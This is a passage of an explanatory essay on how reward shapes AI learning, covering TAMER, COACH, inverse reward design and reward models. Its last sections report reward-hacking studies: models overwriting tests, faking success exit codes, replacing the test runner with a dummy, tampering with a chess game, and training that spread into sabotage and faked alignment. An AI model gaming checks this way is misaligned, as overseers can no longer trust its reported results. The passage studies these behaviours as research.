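| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training with reward made the model far more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts. The pattern was similar for other models, for programming and for problems with pictures. In one set of 30 competition problems, the base model could solve 23 and the reward-trained version could solve 19, all of which the base model could also solve. In a group of programming problems, the base model could solve 23 and the reward-trained version could solve 20, only one of which the base model could not solve.

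With hundreds of attempts, a model could reach some right answers by luck, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. In one set, 24 of the 25 problems had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. Luck is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because the code had to pass a series of tests.

Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger model, had a different effect. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts both were given. In Sutton and Barto's terms, worked solutions provide instructive feedback, whereas rewards provide only evaluative feedback.

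Yue and colleagues concluded that current reward training mostly helps models find solutions they could already produce. This resembles the effect of food on Tolman's rats on day 11. But a rat that knew the way could run straight to the end of the maze, while a base model that is right once in 256 attempts cannot identify the correct one, so it would be of little use to someone without an answer key.

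Reliability also matters more in long tasks. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 10% of the time, it will complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts. If reward raises that to 90% per step, the agent will complete the task about 35% of the time. Making old abilities more reliable can therefore produce a new one, since the agent could already do each step but could not in practice do the whole task.

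### Longer training and harder problems

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that when a model never solves a problem, training has no correct answer to strengthen. Reward might therefore not take the model beyond its starting abilities. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for producing one exact line from a film. A model that initially produced the line about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A model that started at about 0.5% never learned it, and neither did models that the researchers had first trained to avoid the line.

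They then gave partial credit, with more for outputs that needed fewer changes to match the target. With this reward, models could learn behaviour that they had almost no chance of producing at first. Skinner's team had done much the same with the bowling pigeon. But a reward calculated from the target carries far more information than a mark of right or wrong, and calculating it requires knowing the target in advance.

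Longer training can also help. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a project called ProRL, in which models kept learning to solve new problems as training continued on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, but levelled off on others. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation. Reward-trained models often stay so close to their base model that a linear approximation describes the change well. Hard problems raise the average score only modestly, but they do the most to extend what a model can solve, and long training on them gives the model time to move further from its starting point.

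*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026) tracks individual problems through training and finds changes that average scores had hidden. A fair number of problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts at the start became solvable, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. A model trained only on problems it had failed in all eight of its attempts outperformed the base model on difficult tests when each had 256 attempts per problem.

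This is good evidence against the view that reward can only make a model use abilities it already has. It also suggests that the decline Yue and colleagues measured was partly a loss of old solutions, which better training might prevent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports this with a method designed to protect solutions that the base model rarely finds. The method did better than ordinary training, mostly because it lost fewer of those solutions.

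However, "unsolvable" is a loose term here. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts (0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.77). The model may therefore have already been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems, but only very rarely until reward made success more common. No number of failed attempts could entirely rule this out, since a language model gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability. Whether an ability is new depends partly on how rare success must be before we count the ability as absent.

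Researchers have also studied how reward training affects models internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features (patterns of activity) that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in reward training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reward training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented errors in arithmetic. Both findings could be right, because a model might develop a few new features while its knowledge of arithmetic stays the same.

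As of November 2026, researchers were still debating the question, but the results were becoming easier to reconcile. When a base model already solves a kind of problem fairly often, reward mostly makes it more reliable. When it rarely succeeds, reward can extend its abilities if training is long enough and successes occur often enough to learn from. The experiments by Yue and colleagues used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the run in the table lasted 450 steps, so they don't show what much longer training could achieve. AlphaProof practised on about 100 million proofs, and its results suggest that long training can greatly extend a model's abilities when a program can check every answer.

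### Random rewards

If reward mainly brings out what a model already knows, even a poor reward might improve its performance. Rulin Shao and colleagues tested an extreme case by giving random rewards to a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and its test scores rose substantially.

Others doubted the result. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) presents evidence that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining, and reports experiments in which random rewards brought no consistent gain and sometimes made performance worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to parts of the network that seem to retrieve memorised answers. But for this analysis, the researchers counted a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they wanted to show.

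Memorised answers can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems to test OLMo-2, a model whose developers have released copies from many points in its training. Early in pretraining, after 34 billion words and word fragments, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than about half a percentage point. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised it from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. Shortly into mid-training, the next stage, which used more carefully chosen text, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points.

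The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the others gained much less. The researchers tested twelve copies of the model from mid-training, including this one. Their average changes with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three gained more than 10 points.

Mao and colleagues proved that random rewards give the model no information about which answers are correct. The gains must therefore come from what the model had already learned and the text it was given in training. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random strings but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. One run improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction alone seems to have brought out a way of working that random rewards sometimes strengthened.

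Clay and colleagues found that random rewards can help when a model trains on a narrow subject in which it is already likely to be right, but that training with random rewards on a broad mixture of requests made the model's output more random and its abilities worse.

At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy much more than random ones, which is important for the question of whether rewards can be central to learning. The model could not yet do the arithmetic reliably and needed information about which answers were right. Early in pretraining, reward made little difference because the model knew too little to benefit from it.

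### Models that reward themselves

Models can also supply their own rewards. In one common kind of intrinsic reward, a model answers a question several times and gets a reward for each answer that agrees with the majority. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) showed that methods like this all push a model towards the answers it already tends to give. This makes the model more reliable when its most common answer is right, but more consistently wrong when it isn't.

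Accuracy first rose and then fell with every such method they tried. How soon it fell depended mainly on the model's initial knowledge, not on technical settings. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes how the model's own reward keeps rising while its accuracy falls, until in extreme cases it gives the same answer to every problem. This collapse happens more easily with a larger set of training problems, because they can all push the model in the same direction. Removing that shared effect prevented the collapse. He and colleagues found that small sets of problems were much safer, and could help even when the majority answers were wrong.

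They had more lasting success when models checked answers to problems that are easier to check than to solve. For example, finding a number that satisfies an equation may be hard, but substituting it to see whether the two sides match is easy. In their early tests, rewards based on these checks kept improving the model without a collapse, because the checks did not depend on how confident the model was.

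Another group of methods takes its rewards from ordinary text. A model reasons about a passage, predicts what comes next, and receives a reward if it is right. This makes the distinction between pretraining and reward training less clear, since the text provides the correct answer in both. However, in pretraining the model learns directly from the word that came next, whereas here it learns from a score for its guess.

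## Agents designed to treat reward as evidence of what is wanted

In most of the training experiments above, the agent treated its reward as something to collect. But people who teach by reward mostly seem to use it to communicate, as Ho and colleagues found with their virtual dogs. Since the 1990s, some engineers have therefore designed agents that use rewards to work out what somebody wants.

### Reward as a specification

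Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti trained simulated and real robots by reinforcement. In *Robot shaping* (1994), they reported that the robots learned best when both the structure of the control program and the order of training matched the structure of the task.

The rewards came from the reinforcement program, software that scored what the robot did. *Incremental Robot Shaping*, which Dorigo and Colombetti later wrote with Joseba Urzelai and Dario Floreano, describes this program as a high-level specification of the desired behaviour. Learning translates the specification into a controller, the program that turns what the robot senses into movements. The result also depends on the robot's surroundings. Avoiding obstacles in an office differs from avoiding them in a space full of small, scattered objects. A robot can adapt to details that its designer doesn't know about.

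On this view, a trained robot can fail because it did not learn what the engineers taught it or because they taught it the wrong thing. A high total reward rules out only the first cause, so engineers also have to check the robot's behaviour against what they originally wanted.

Colombetti and Dorigo (1994) gave a simulated robot a "reinforcement sensor", which indicated whether its last feedback had been a reward or a punishment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback changes the robot's rules, but the robot can't use it as a fact about its present situation. With the sensor, it could learn a rule such as "if I have just been punished, try the other direction". The robot learned rules for recovering from errors this way, without anyone programming them.

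The researchers were teaching the robot sequences in which the right action depends on what it has already done, and it can infer from a punishment that it has lost its place. They also let the robot send signals to the trainer, who couldn't always tell from watching whether a move was right.

A punishment doesn't show what the robot should have done instead, so the learning rule in *Incremental Robot Shaping* relies on a guess. Each motor command is a string of 0s and 1s, and when a command is punished, the rule makes the opposite string more likely. This guess must be right if there are only two commands, but a three-digit command has seven alternatives, and the rule still favors the opposite one.

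### Predicting the trainer's feedback

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method called TAMER. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it has just done and another to disapprove. From these key presses the agent learns to predict the feedback for each action, and it takes the action with the highest prediction:

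chosen action = the a that maximises Ĥ(s, a)

Here Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted feedback for action a in state s. After each key press, the agent uses the feedback to correct its prediction. It learns nothing from silence, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

A TAMER agent doesn't add up the feedback it expects later, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0, so it has no reason to walk in circles to collect more reward. Knox and Stone could ignore future feedback because they assumed that the trainer had already considered each action's long-term effects. If an action is bad in the long run, an attentive trainer will disapprove of it straight away.

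A trainer's judgement gives an agent a fast start, but it can limit how far the agent gets. Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by their third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines per game on average. One program that learned from the game's own score cleared about 5 lines in its third game and reached 50 only after 120 games. But two other programs that learned from the score eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, after 3,000 and 5,000 games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their agents any further.

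An agent can sometimes become better at a task than the people who train it, because people can often recognise a good move that they could not have made. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a later version of TAMER that used a deep neural network and outperformed its human trainers at the task they had taught it.

TAMER fails when the trainer's feedback ignores an action's later consequences. If a trainer rewards a TAMER agent only for entering a house, as an owner might reward a dog, the agent learns to take the last step but gets no guidance on the steps before it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this weakness on a simulated grid, where TAMER did badly when the feedback scored only the immediate result of each step, whereas a standard reward-maximising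 learner did well.

### Feedback as a comment on current behaviour

TAMER also works best if the trainer always gives the same feedback for the same action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people do this by asking them to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, some people saw a dog that walked straight through the green tiles, others saw one that took an unnecessary detour, and the rest saw one that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

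The researchers compared the feedback people gave for the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50. People who had been training the bad dog gave the step +9.8 on average. Those whose dog had taken the detour all along gave −18.3, and those whose dog had previously been perfect gave −10.8. Individuals varied widely, but on average people praised a step if it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and criticised the same step if it didn't.

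MacGlashan and colleagues modelled this feedback as the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the learner always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 0 = +5. If it always takes the best, the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 10 = −5. The advantage of the best action falls from +10 to 0 as the learner adopts it, which may be why trainers praise less as a pupil improves.

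Their method, COACH, uses the feedback directly to change the learner's behaviour:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the settings that control the learner's behaviour, f is the feedback and α is the step size. π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to adjust the settings to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) stops common actions from becoming even more likely just because the learner tries them more often. GRPO uses advantages in a similar way, but calculates them from a group of scores instead of getting them from a person, as COACH does.

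One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined other behaviours. The researcher knew how COACH worked, so an ordinary owner might do less well.

The researchers also found a case in which praise caused a robot trained with TAMER to unlearn a behavior. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, so it came to predict a large reward for staying. When they later gave it one ordinary reward for staying, the reward was smaller than predicted, so the robot lowered its prediction and drove off. Under COACH, by contrast, any reward for an action makes that action more likely.

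COACH depends on the trainer knowing what the learner currently tends to do, which the trainer can judge only by watching. Shah and colleagues showed that COACH can also settle on poor behaviour under two other kinds of feedback, in which the trainer scores the immediate result of each step or marks steps right or wrong, because it ignores the discount rate, γ. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. An agent with a γ below 0.6 should go right, since 4 + 10γ is then less than 10, but COACH treats γ as 1 and goes left. Shah and colleagues corrected this and proved that their version converges under all three kinds of feedback, provided the trainer is consistent.

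They also proved that a reward-maximising learner will learn what the trainer wants if it gets 1 for each correct step and 0 for each wrong one. The proof assumes that the learner can go on earning 1s for ever by behaving correctly. It doesn't apply to Fido, who stops getting biscuits once he reaches the door and so could earn more by stepping back and forth than by going home.

### Working back from a written reward

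Most engineers write a reward in advance rather than giving rewards as the robot learns. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat even a written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assumed that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the places they have in mind. A written reward is therefore weak evidence of what the designer wants in places the designer never considered.

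The robot calculates how likely each possible intended reward is by

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w is a possible set of intended values for each kind of terrain, w̃ is the set the designer wrote down, and M is the place the designer had in mind. φ̃ counts the squares of each terrain that a robot following the written reward would cross there, so w·φ̃ is what that behaviour would be worth if w were the intended reward. β is how good the robot believes the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written.

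Suppose a designer, Alice, is thinking of a garden where a robot can take a path across six squares of dirt or cut across four squares of grass. Each dirt square carries a reward of −1, and Alice writes a reward that sends the robot along the path. To keep the calculation short, we assume she had only two rewards to choose from, one for each route, and set β to 1.

If the true penalty for grass is 2 a square, the path is worth −6 and the lawn −8, so the probability that Alice writes the path reward is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or 0.88. If the true penalty is 1 a square, the lawn is worth −4 and the probability is 0.12. A robot that initially treated the two penalties as equally likely would, after seeing the path reward, assign an 88% probability to Alice wanting it to keep off the grass.

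Now suppose the robot comes to a place with lava. Neither garden route had any lava, so Alice was equally likely to write the reward she wrote whatever she thinks of lava. Her reward gives lava a value of 0 only because she never thought about it. The robot should therefore keep its earlier beliefs about lava's value, which might be that −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely.

The robot can take a short route across four squares of dirt and one of lava, or a detour across eight squares of dirt. The short route is worth −14, −4 or +6, depending on the value of lava, and the detour is worth −8. A robot that takes the written reward literally values the short route at −4, so it drives into the lava. A robot that correctly infers that the value of lava is uncertain, but plans using the average, does the same, because the short route's average value is also −4. Only a robot that compares the worst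 cases, −14 and −8, takes the detour, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined the inference with cautious planning.

In their simulations, this kept the robot out of lava more often than following the reward literally did, even when the robot had only 50 numerical measurements of each square and no lava detector. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as the target. The inference became harder because the written reward now applied to the labels, and no simple weighting of the 50 measurements matches those labels exactly.

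A robot this cautious also avoids good things its designer didn't foresee, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested it should ask the designer instead, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed this idea. The method also needs the intended reward to be among the possibilities the robot considers, and the researchers assumed that designers' errors are random and follow a simple pattern. If designers make the same mistake repeatedly, the robot will treat it as something they want.

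### Learning a score from comparisons

For many tasks nobody can write a good reward function, but people can say which of two attempts they prefer. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on such comparisons and then used it to train an agent. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person will prefer one output to the other:

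P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of outputs A and B. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made. Only the differences matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities.

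This first step infers what people want from what they chose. In the second step, developers use the scores as rewards, and the agent learns to produce whatever scores highest. Although its reward comes from an inference about people, the agent itself doesn't interpret anyone's wishes.

The second step can lose much of the information gained in the first. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The formula then gives A a score only 0.41 higher than B's, which reflects the divided opinion. But if GRPO compares these two answers, it rescales the scores and gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1. It would give the same advantages if A's score were 5 higher and almost everyone preferred A. Training therefore pushes the model towards A equally hard in both cases, although the usual penalty for moving far from the starting point holds the model back somewhat.

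The formula also assumes that a single scale can represent everyone's preferences. If half of people strongly want short answers and half strongly want long ones, the reward model gives both the same score, just as it would if nobody had a preference. A reward model can also fit people's choices by relying on features that merely happen to accompany what people like. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) cites work by Tien and colleagues, who found that this often happens when reward models are trained on comparisons. An agent that maximises the score will then produce more of those features, which is one route to reward hacking.

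Hadfield-Menell's robot planned with a range of possible rewards, so it could act cautiously where they differed. An ordinary reward model gives each output a single score, even when the output is unlike any that people compared.

### Instructions and descriptions

Teachers can also say what they want. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues compared two kinds of message in a mushroom-picking game. Each mushroom's value depends on its colour and pattern, and the learner repeatedly chooses one of three. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, such as the spotted red one, while a description gives the value of a feature, for example that blue is worth −2.

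Which kind is better depends on how many choices the learner will make before it hears from the teacher again. If it will make H choices, the average value of a message is

(1/H) × value now + (1 − 1/H) × value later

Suppose an instruction is worth 2 for the present choice and 0.5 for each later one, while a description is worth 1.5 now and 1 for each later choice. The instruction is better for a single choice. Over two choices, both average 1.25 per choice, and over four the description is better, averaging 1.125 to the instruction's 0.875. The description is more useful later because a description of blue applies to every blue mushroom, whereas an instruction to pick a particular mushroom is of little use once that mushroom is out of reach.

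The researchers then asked people to advise tourists who would visit one, two or four mushroom patches. The 99 people whose answers they kept sent 2,772 messages. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting two or four. Simulated learners started from these messages and learned from the rewards of their own choices. The table shows the average value of the choices each message would lead to in future patches, and how much less reward a learner earned over 25 choices than it would have by always choosing the best mushroom.

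| How the learner used the message | Value of future choices | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Had no message | – | 12.14 |
| Took it literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumed the speaker was thinking of one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumed the speaker was thinking of four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Inferred how far ahead the speaker was thinking | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Knew how many patches the tourist would visit | 0.93 | 9.42 |

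One message reduced the loss by between 16% and 22%. People chose each message from a menu of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions, so it carried at most log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits, compared with one bit for a mark of right or wrong. The learners that interpreted the message got more from it than the literal learner did, because they also considered why the speaker had chosen it. For example, if a guide with only one patch in mind recommends a spotted red mushroom, that mushroom is probably the best of the three on view, but it may not be the best of all.

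Reading too much into a message can be worse than taking it literally. In simulations for *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), the same researchers paired a speaker who was thinking only of the present choice with a learner that assumed the speaker was also thinking of later ones. The learner drew general lessons from advice about one patch and did worse than a learner that took the advice literally. When the speakers were real people, even learners with a fixed assumption about how far ahead the speaker was thinking beat the literal one on average, so the danger was smaller. But the game was unusually simple, because the learner already knew what every message meant and no choice affected the next.

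### Keeping a teacher's values after the teacher leaves

A trainer's key presses and a parent's smiles eventually stop. In the earlier example of Maria, the toddler kept trying to open a box after her mother had stopped smiling and left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner simulated how a learner might persist like this. Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid with obstacles, and each step forward reduced its reward by 0.045. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square, then left after 6,000 attempts.

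After the caregiver left, an ordinary reward-maximising agent soon stopped going to the green square, because moving still carried a penalty and no reward now offset it. A second agent had used the caregiver's rewards to train a model that predicted them. With the caregiver gone, it used the predictions as its reward and kept reaching the square as often as before.

The first agent could also have kept its habit by ceasing to learn. The internal reward was more useful when the task changed. When agents that had trained with one obstacle moved to grids with five, those that kept learning from their internal reward did significantly better than those that had stopped learning, and about as well as those that still had the caregiver. It is easier to recognise that a green square is good than to know the way to it in every new grid, so the agents' idea of the goal transferred better than their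 habits.

The second agent still treats reward as a quantity to collect, only with a copy in place of the caregiver's reward. When the researchers trained the copy on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward went up after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the green square less often because it had learned to go round in loops that the faulty copy rewarded.

### Learning from written feedback

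Language models can read comments as well as scores. In 2023, Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, in which a model that fails at a task writes itself a note about what went wrong and reads the note before it tries again. The note doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model loses the lesson if someone deletes the note.

More recent work tries to make models retain what they learn from feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) considers a model that gets written comments during training but not afterwards. The paper points out that some feedback, such as the result of running code, will still be available when people use the model, but comments from people mostly won't be.

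It proposes two methods. In one, the model revises its answer after reading a comment, and trains to produce the improved answer on its first attempt. In the other, the model also trains to predict the comment, much as TAMER predicts a key press. In tests of reasoning, mathematics and creative writing, both methods significantly outperformed strong alternatives that used rewards and written feedback.

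When a model trained with GRPO gets every answer in a group wrong, it learns nothing from the scores on that question. A comment that identifies the mistake may lead to a correct answer, which training can then strengthen. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses comments this way to guide what the model tries next. Much of the improvement comes from instruction, as when a parent answers "I goed" with "you went", and the reward mainly confirms that the new answer works.

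The comments often come from another language model, and the paper warns that training may reinforce that model's biases. A mistaken comment may mislead a learner more than a mistaken score, because the comment also explains what to do.

### When the learner misjudges its teacher

The main weakness of all these methods is that they need some assumption about how the teacher's signals relate to the teacher's wishes. If that assumption is wrong, more feedback can make the learner more certain of a false conclusion.

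Many people in Ho and colleagues' first experiment rewarded steps along the path in either direction. Suppose a dog on the path can go forward or back, and gets a biscuit three times for going back. If the dog is an action-signalling learner, it takes each biscuit to mean "correct" and multiplies the odds that it should go back by 7.4. After three biscuits, it is 99.8% sure that it should go back.

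The learner can protect itself by considering more than one kind of teacher, as some learners in the mushroom game did when they inferred how far ahead the speaker was thinking. Suppose it thinks its owner is equally likely to reward only correct steps or every step on the path. It expects a biscuit 88% of the time for a step the owner means to reward and 12% of the time for any other. Now three biscuits for going back make it only about 67% sure that going back is correct, because an owner who rewards every step on the path would have given them anyway. More biscuits for the same step would hardly change this.

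The dog can learn more by trying the other direction. If it steps towards the house and gets a biscuit for that too, it becomes about 94% sure that its owner rewards any step on the path, and its confidence that it should go back falls to 53%. It then knows that these biscuits don't show which way to go. But this works only because the dog had already considered an owner who rewards every step on the path. If the teacher follows a rule that the learner never considered, the learner may still become confident in the wrong rule.

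## What language models learn from the rewards they are trained on

An action-signalling learner treats a reward as evidence of what its teacher wants because a programmer designed it to. Language models have no such rule built in. When developers reward a model for an answer, it might acquire a habit of answering like that, a desire for reward, or a belief about what the developers want. Any of these would make such answers more common during training, but they lead to different behaviour later, when the model is given a task where cheating is easy or where nobody is scoring its answers.

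### How reward reaches a model

In ordinary reward training, the model never receives the reward as an input. The training code uses the reward to adjust the model's parameters, and the model starts the next problem with no record of the reward. It can therefore become very good at earning reward without representing reward. Thorndike thought his cats learned in much the same way, without coming to expect anything.

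Some programs do take rewards as an input, and others learn to predict reward and use those predictions to plan. A coding agent can often run the tests that decide its reward, so it receives something close to its score while it works.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that reward need not become a trained agent's goal. He counts an agent as pursuing reward only if it reliably prefers getting the reward to doing the task when it can't have both. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations active at those moments, which are about rubbish, bins and the robot's own arm movements. Even if the robot later works out that the button changes its parameters, this gives it no motive to press the button, because it did nothing in training for the button's sake.

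Training favours whichever agents earn the most reward, but Turner argues that agents can earn just as much by pursuing anything that always accompanied the reward. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but most animals pursue food and mates rather than descendants. Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a small example by training a program on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program kept running to the right, which had earned the reward just as well during training.

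Turner allows for exceptions. If an agent already acts on thoughts like "this will be rewarding", reward will strengthen those thoughts. Training on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might also favour an interest in reward, since reward may be one of the few things the tasks have in common. He had not yet analysed what happens when an agent starts as a pretrained language model. This gap matters because such a model has read a great deal about exams, software tests and people who game them, so it may begin reward training already able to reason about what a grader will accept.

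Steven Byrnes, who criticised "Reward is enough", expects an agent that plans with learned values to want whatever noticeable event has regularly come just before reward. For the robot, that could be the button being pressed. Suppose the trainer presses it for nine pieces of rubbish out of ten, each press is worth 1, and the discount rate γ is 0.9. Under the temporal-difference rule, the value of a pressed button approaches 1, while the value of rubbish in the bin approaches 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. A robot that could reach the button would then prefer pressing it to tidying up. It might still ignore the wire behind the wall, because it has never seen the wire before a reward.

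Whether a learner comes to want the button depends partly on how it learns. Methods like GRPO adjust actions directly and don't have to store a value for the button. A learner that stores values and plans with them can come to want it more directly.

In a follow-up, *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, Turner argues that the vocabulary of RL has misled researchers. He prefers "reinforcement" to "reward", which suggests something pleasant that a system will seek out, and "policy" to "agent" for a trained system. Some readers thought this impractical because psychologists already use "reinforcement" only for increases in a behaviour. Byrnes would rather keep the usual words and correct people's intuitions about them.

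Another reader made the more substantial point that prediction constrains a model at every word, whereas a reward at the end of a long task leaves it much freer in how to get there. Such training may therefore be more likely to produce internal goals. The model has this freedom because a reward carries so little information. For example, a model whose goal is good code and one whose goal is passing tests would both score 1 for passing a test.

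### Models that learn to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. It tests Turner's argument, because a model that has learned only a set of tricks should use them where they fit, while one that pursues reward should look for new tricks everywhere.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a wide range of programming tasks with exploitable scoring, without telling them about the exploits. Both models found many, including overwriting tests, printing expected answers read from a file, and ending a program early with a code that meant "success". The researchers had tried to build one group of tasks so that no single trick would always work, but GPT-OSS defeated this safeguard by replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy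 that always reported success. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, whereas Kimi never announced what it was about to do.

Both models also cheated more than before on several tests they hadn't trained on, including one where they could tamper with a chess game against a strong program. But in a maze task, where they could have searched the computer for the file that calculated the reward, they usually didn't look. The few times they found the file, they exploited it successfully. They tended to try the first exploit they came up with and then stop.

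Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a general desire for reward, which should have increased cheating fairly evenly wherever there was a score to exploit. Other explanations are possible, because nearly all the training tasks involved software, a small penalty for length may have discouraged searching, and longer training might have produced a more consistent drive.

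EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a similar collection of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after training on some of these exploits, models in the Qwen family used other exploits significantly more often only when the researchers asked them to. GPT-OSS models did so whether or not anyone asked. In terms of the learning–performance distinction, training made the Qwen models more able to cheat but not noticeably more inclined to, while the GPT-OSS models became both more able and more inclined.

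What a model learns before reward training also affects what it learns from rewards. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, used a task that let them check separately whether a model's answer passed the tests and whether its mathematics was correct. The model learned to cheat even when only 1% of the worked examples in an earlier training stage contained cheating. Reward training then made cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task. Reward acts on abilities in much the same way, by strengthening what the model can already produce.

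### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers don't want. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to imitate examples, with no reward, in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The models also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the examples. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

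In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a similar spread after reward training. They used programming tasks from the company's real training that a model could pass by cheating. To make sure the models found the exploits, the researchers either first trained them on documents describing the exploits or described the exploits in the prompt. The models learned to cheat and, according to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, also showed misalignment on every test the researchers ran, including tests for sabotage, cooperation with malicious people, and pretending to share their developers' aims.

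MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to repair the models with ordinary safety training based on human feedback. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that this removed the misalignment in tests that resembled a chat, but that up to 70% of it remained when the model was tested as an agent.

In another remedy, the researchers kept the reward the same but told the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since begun to use this method, called inoculation prompting, in training Claude.

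A sentence permitting a model to cheat changed what it learned from being rewarded for cheating, which suggests that reward does more than strengthen whatever a model did. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that models have learned from human text to associate cheating with bad character, so rewarding forbidden cheating also strengthens the bad character. When the developers permit the cheating, it no longer implies anything about character.

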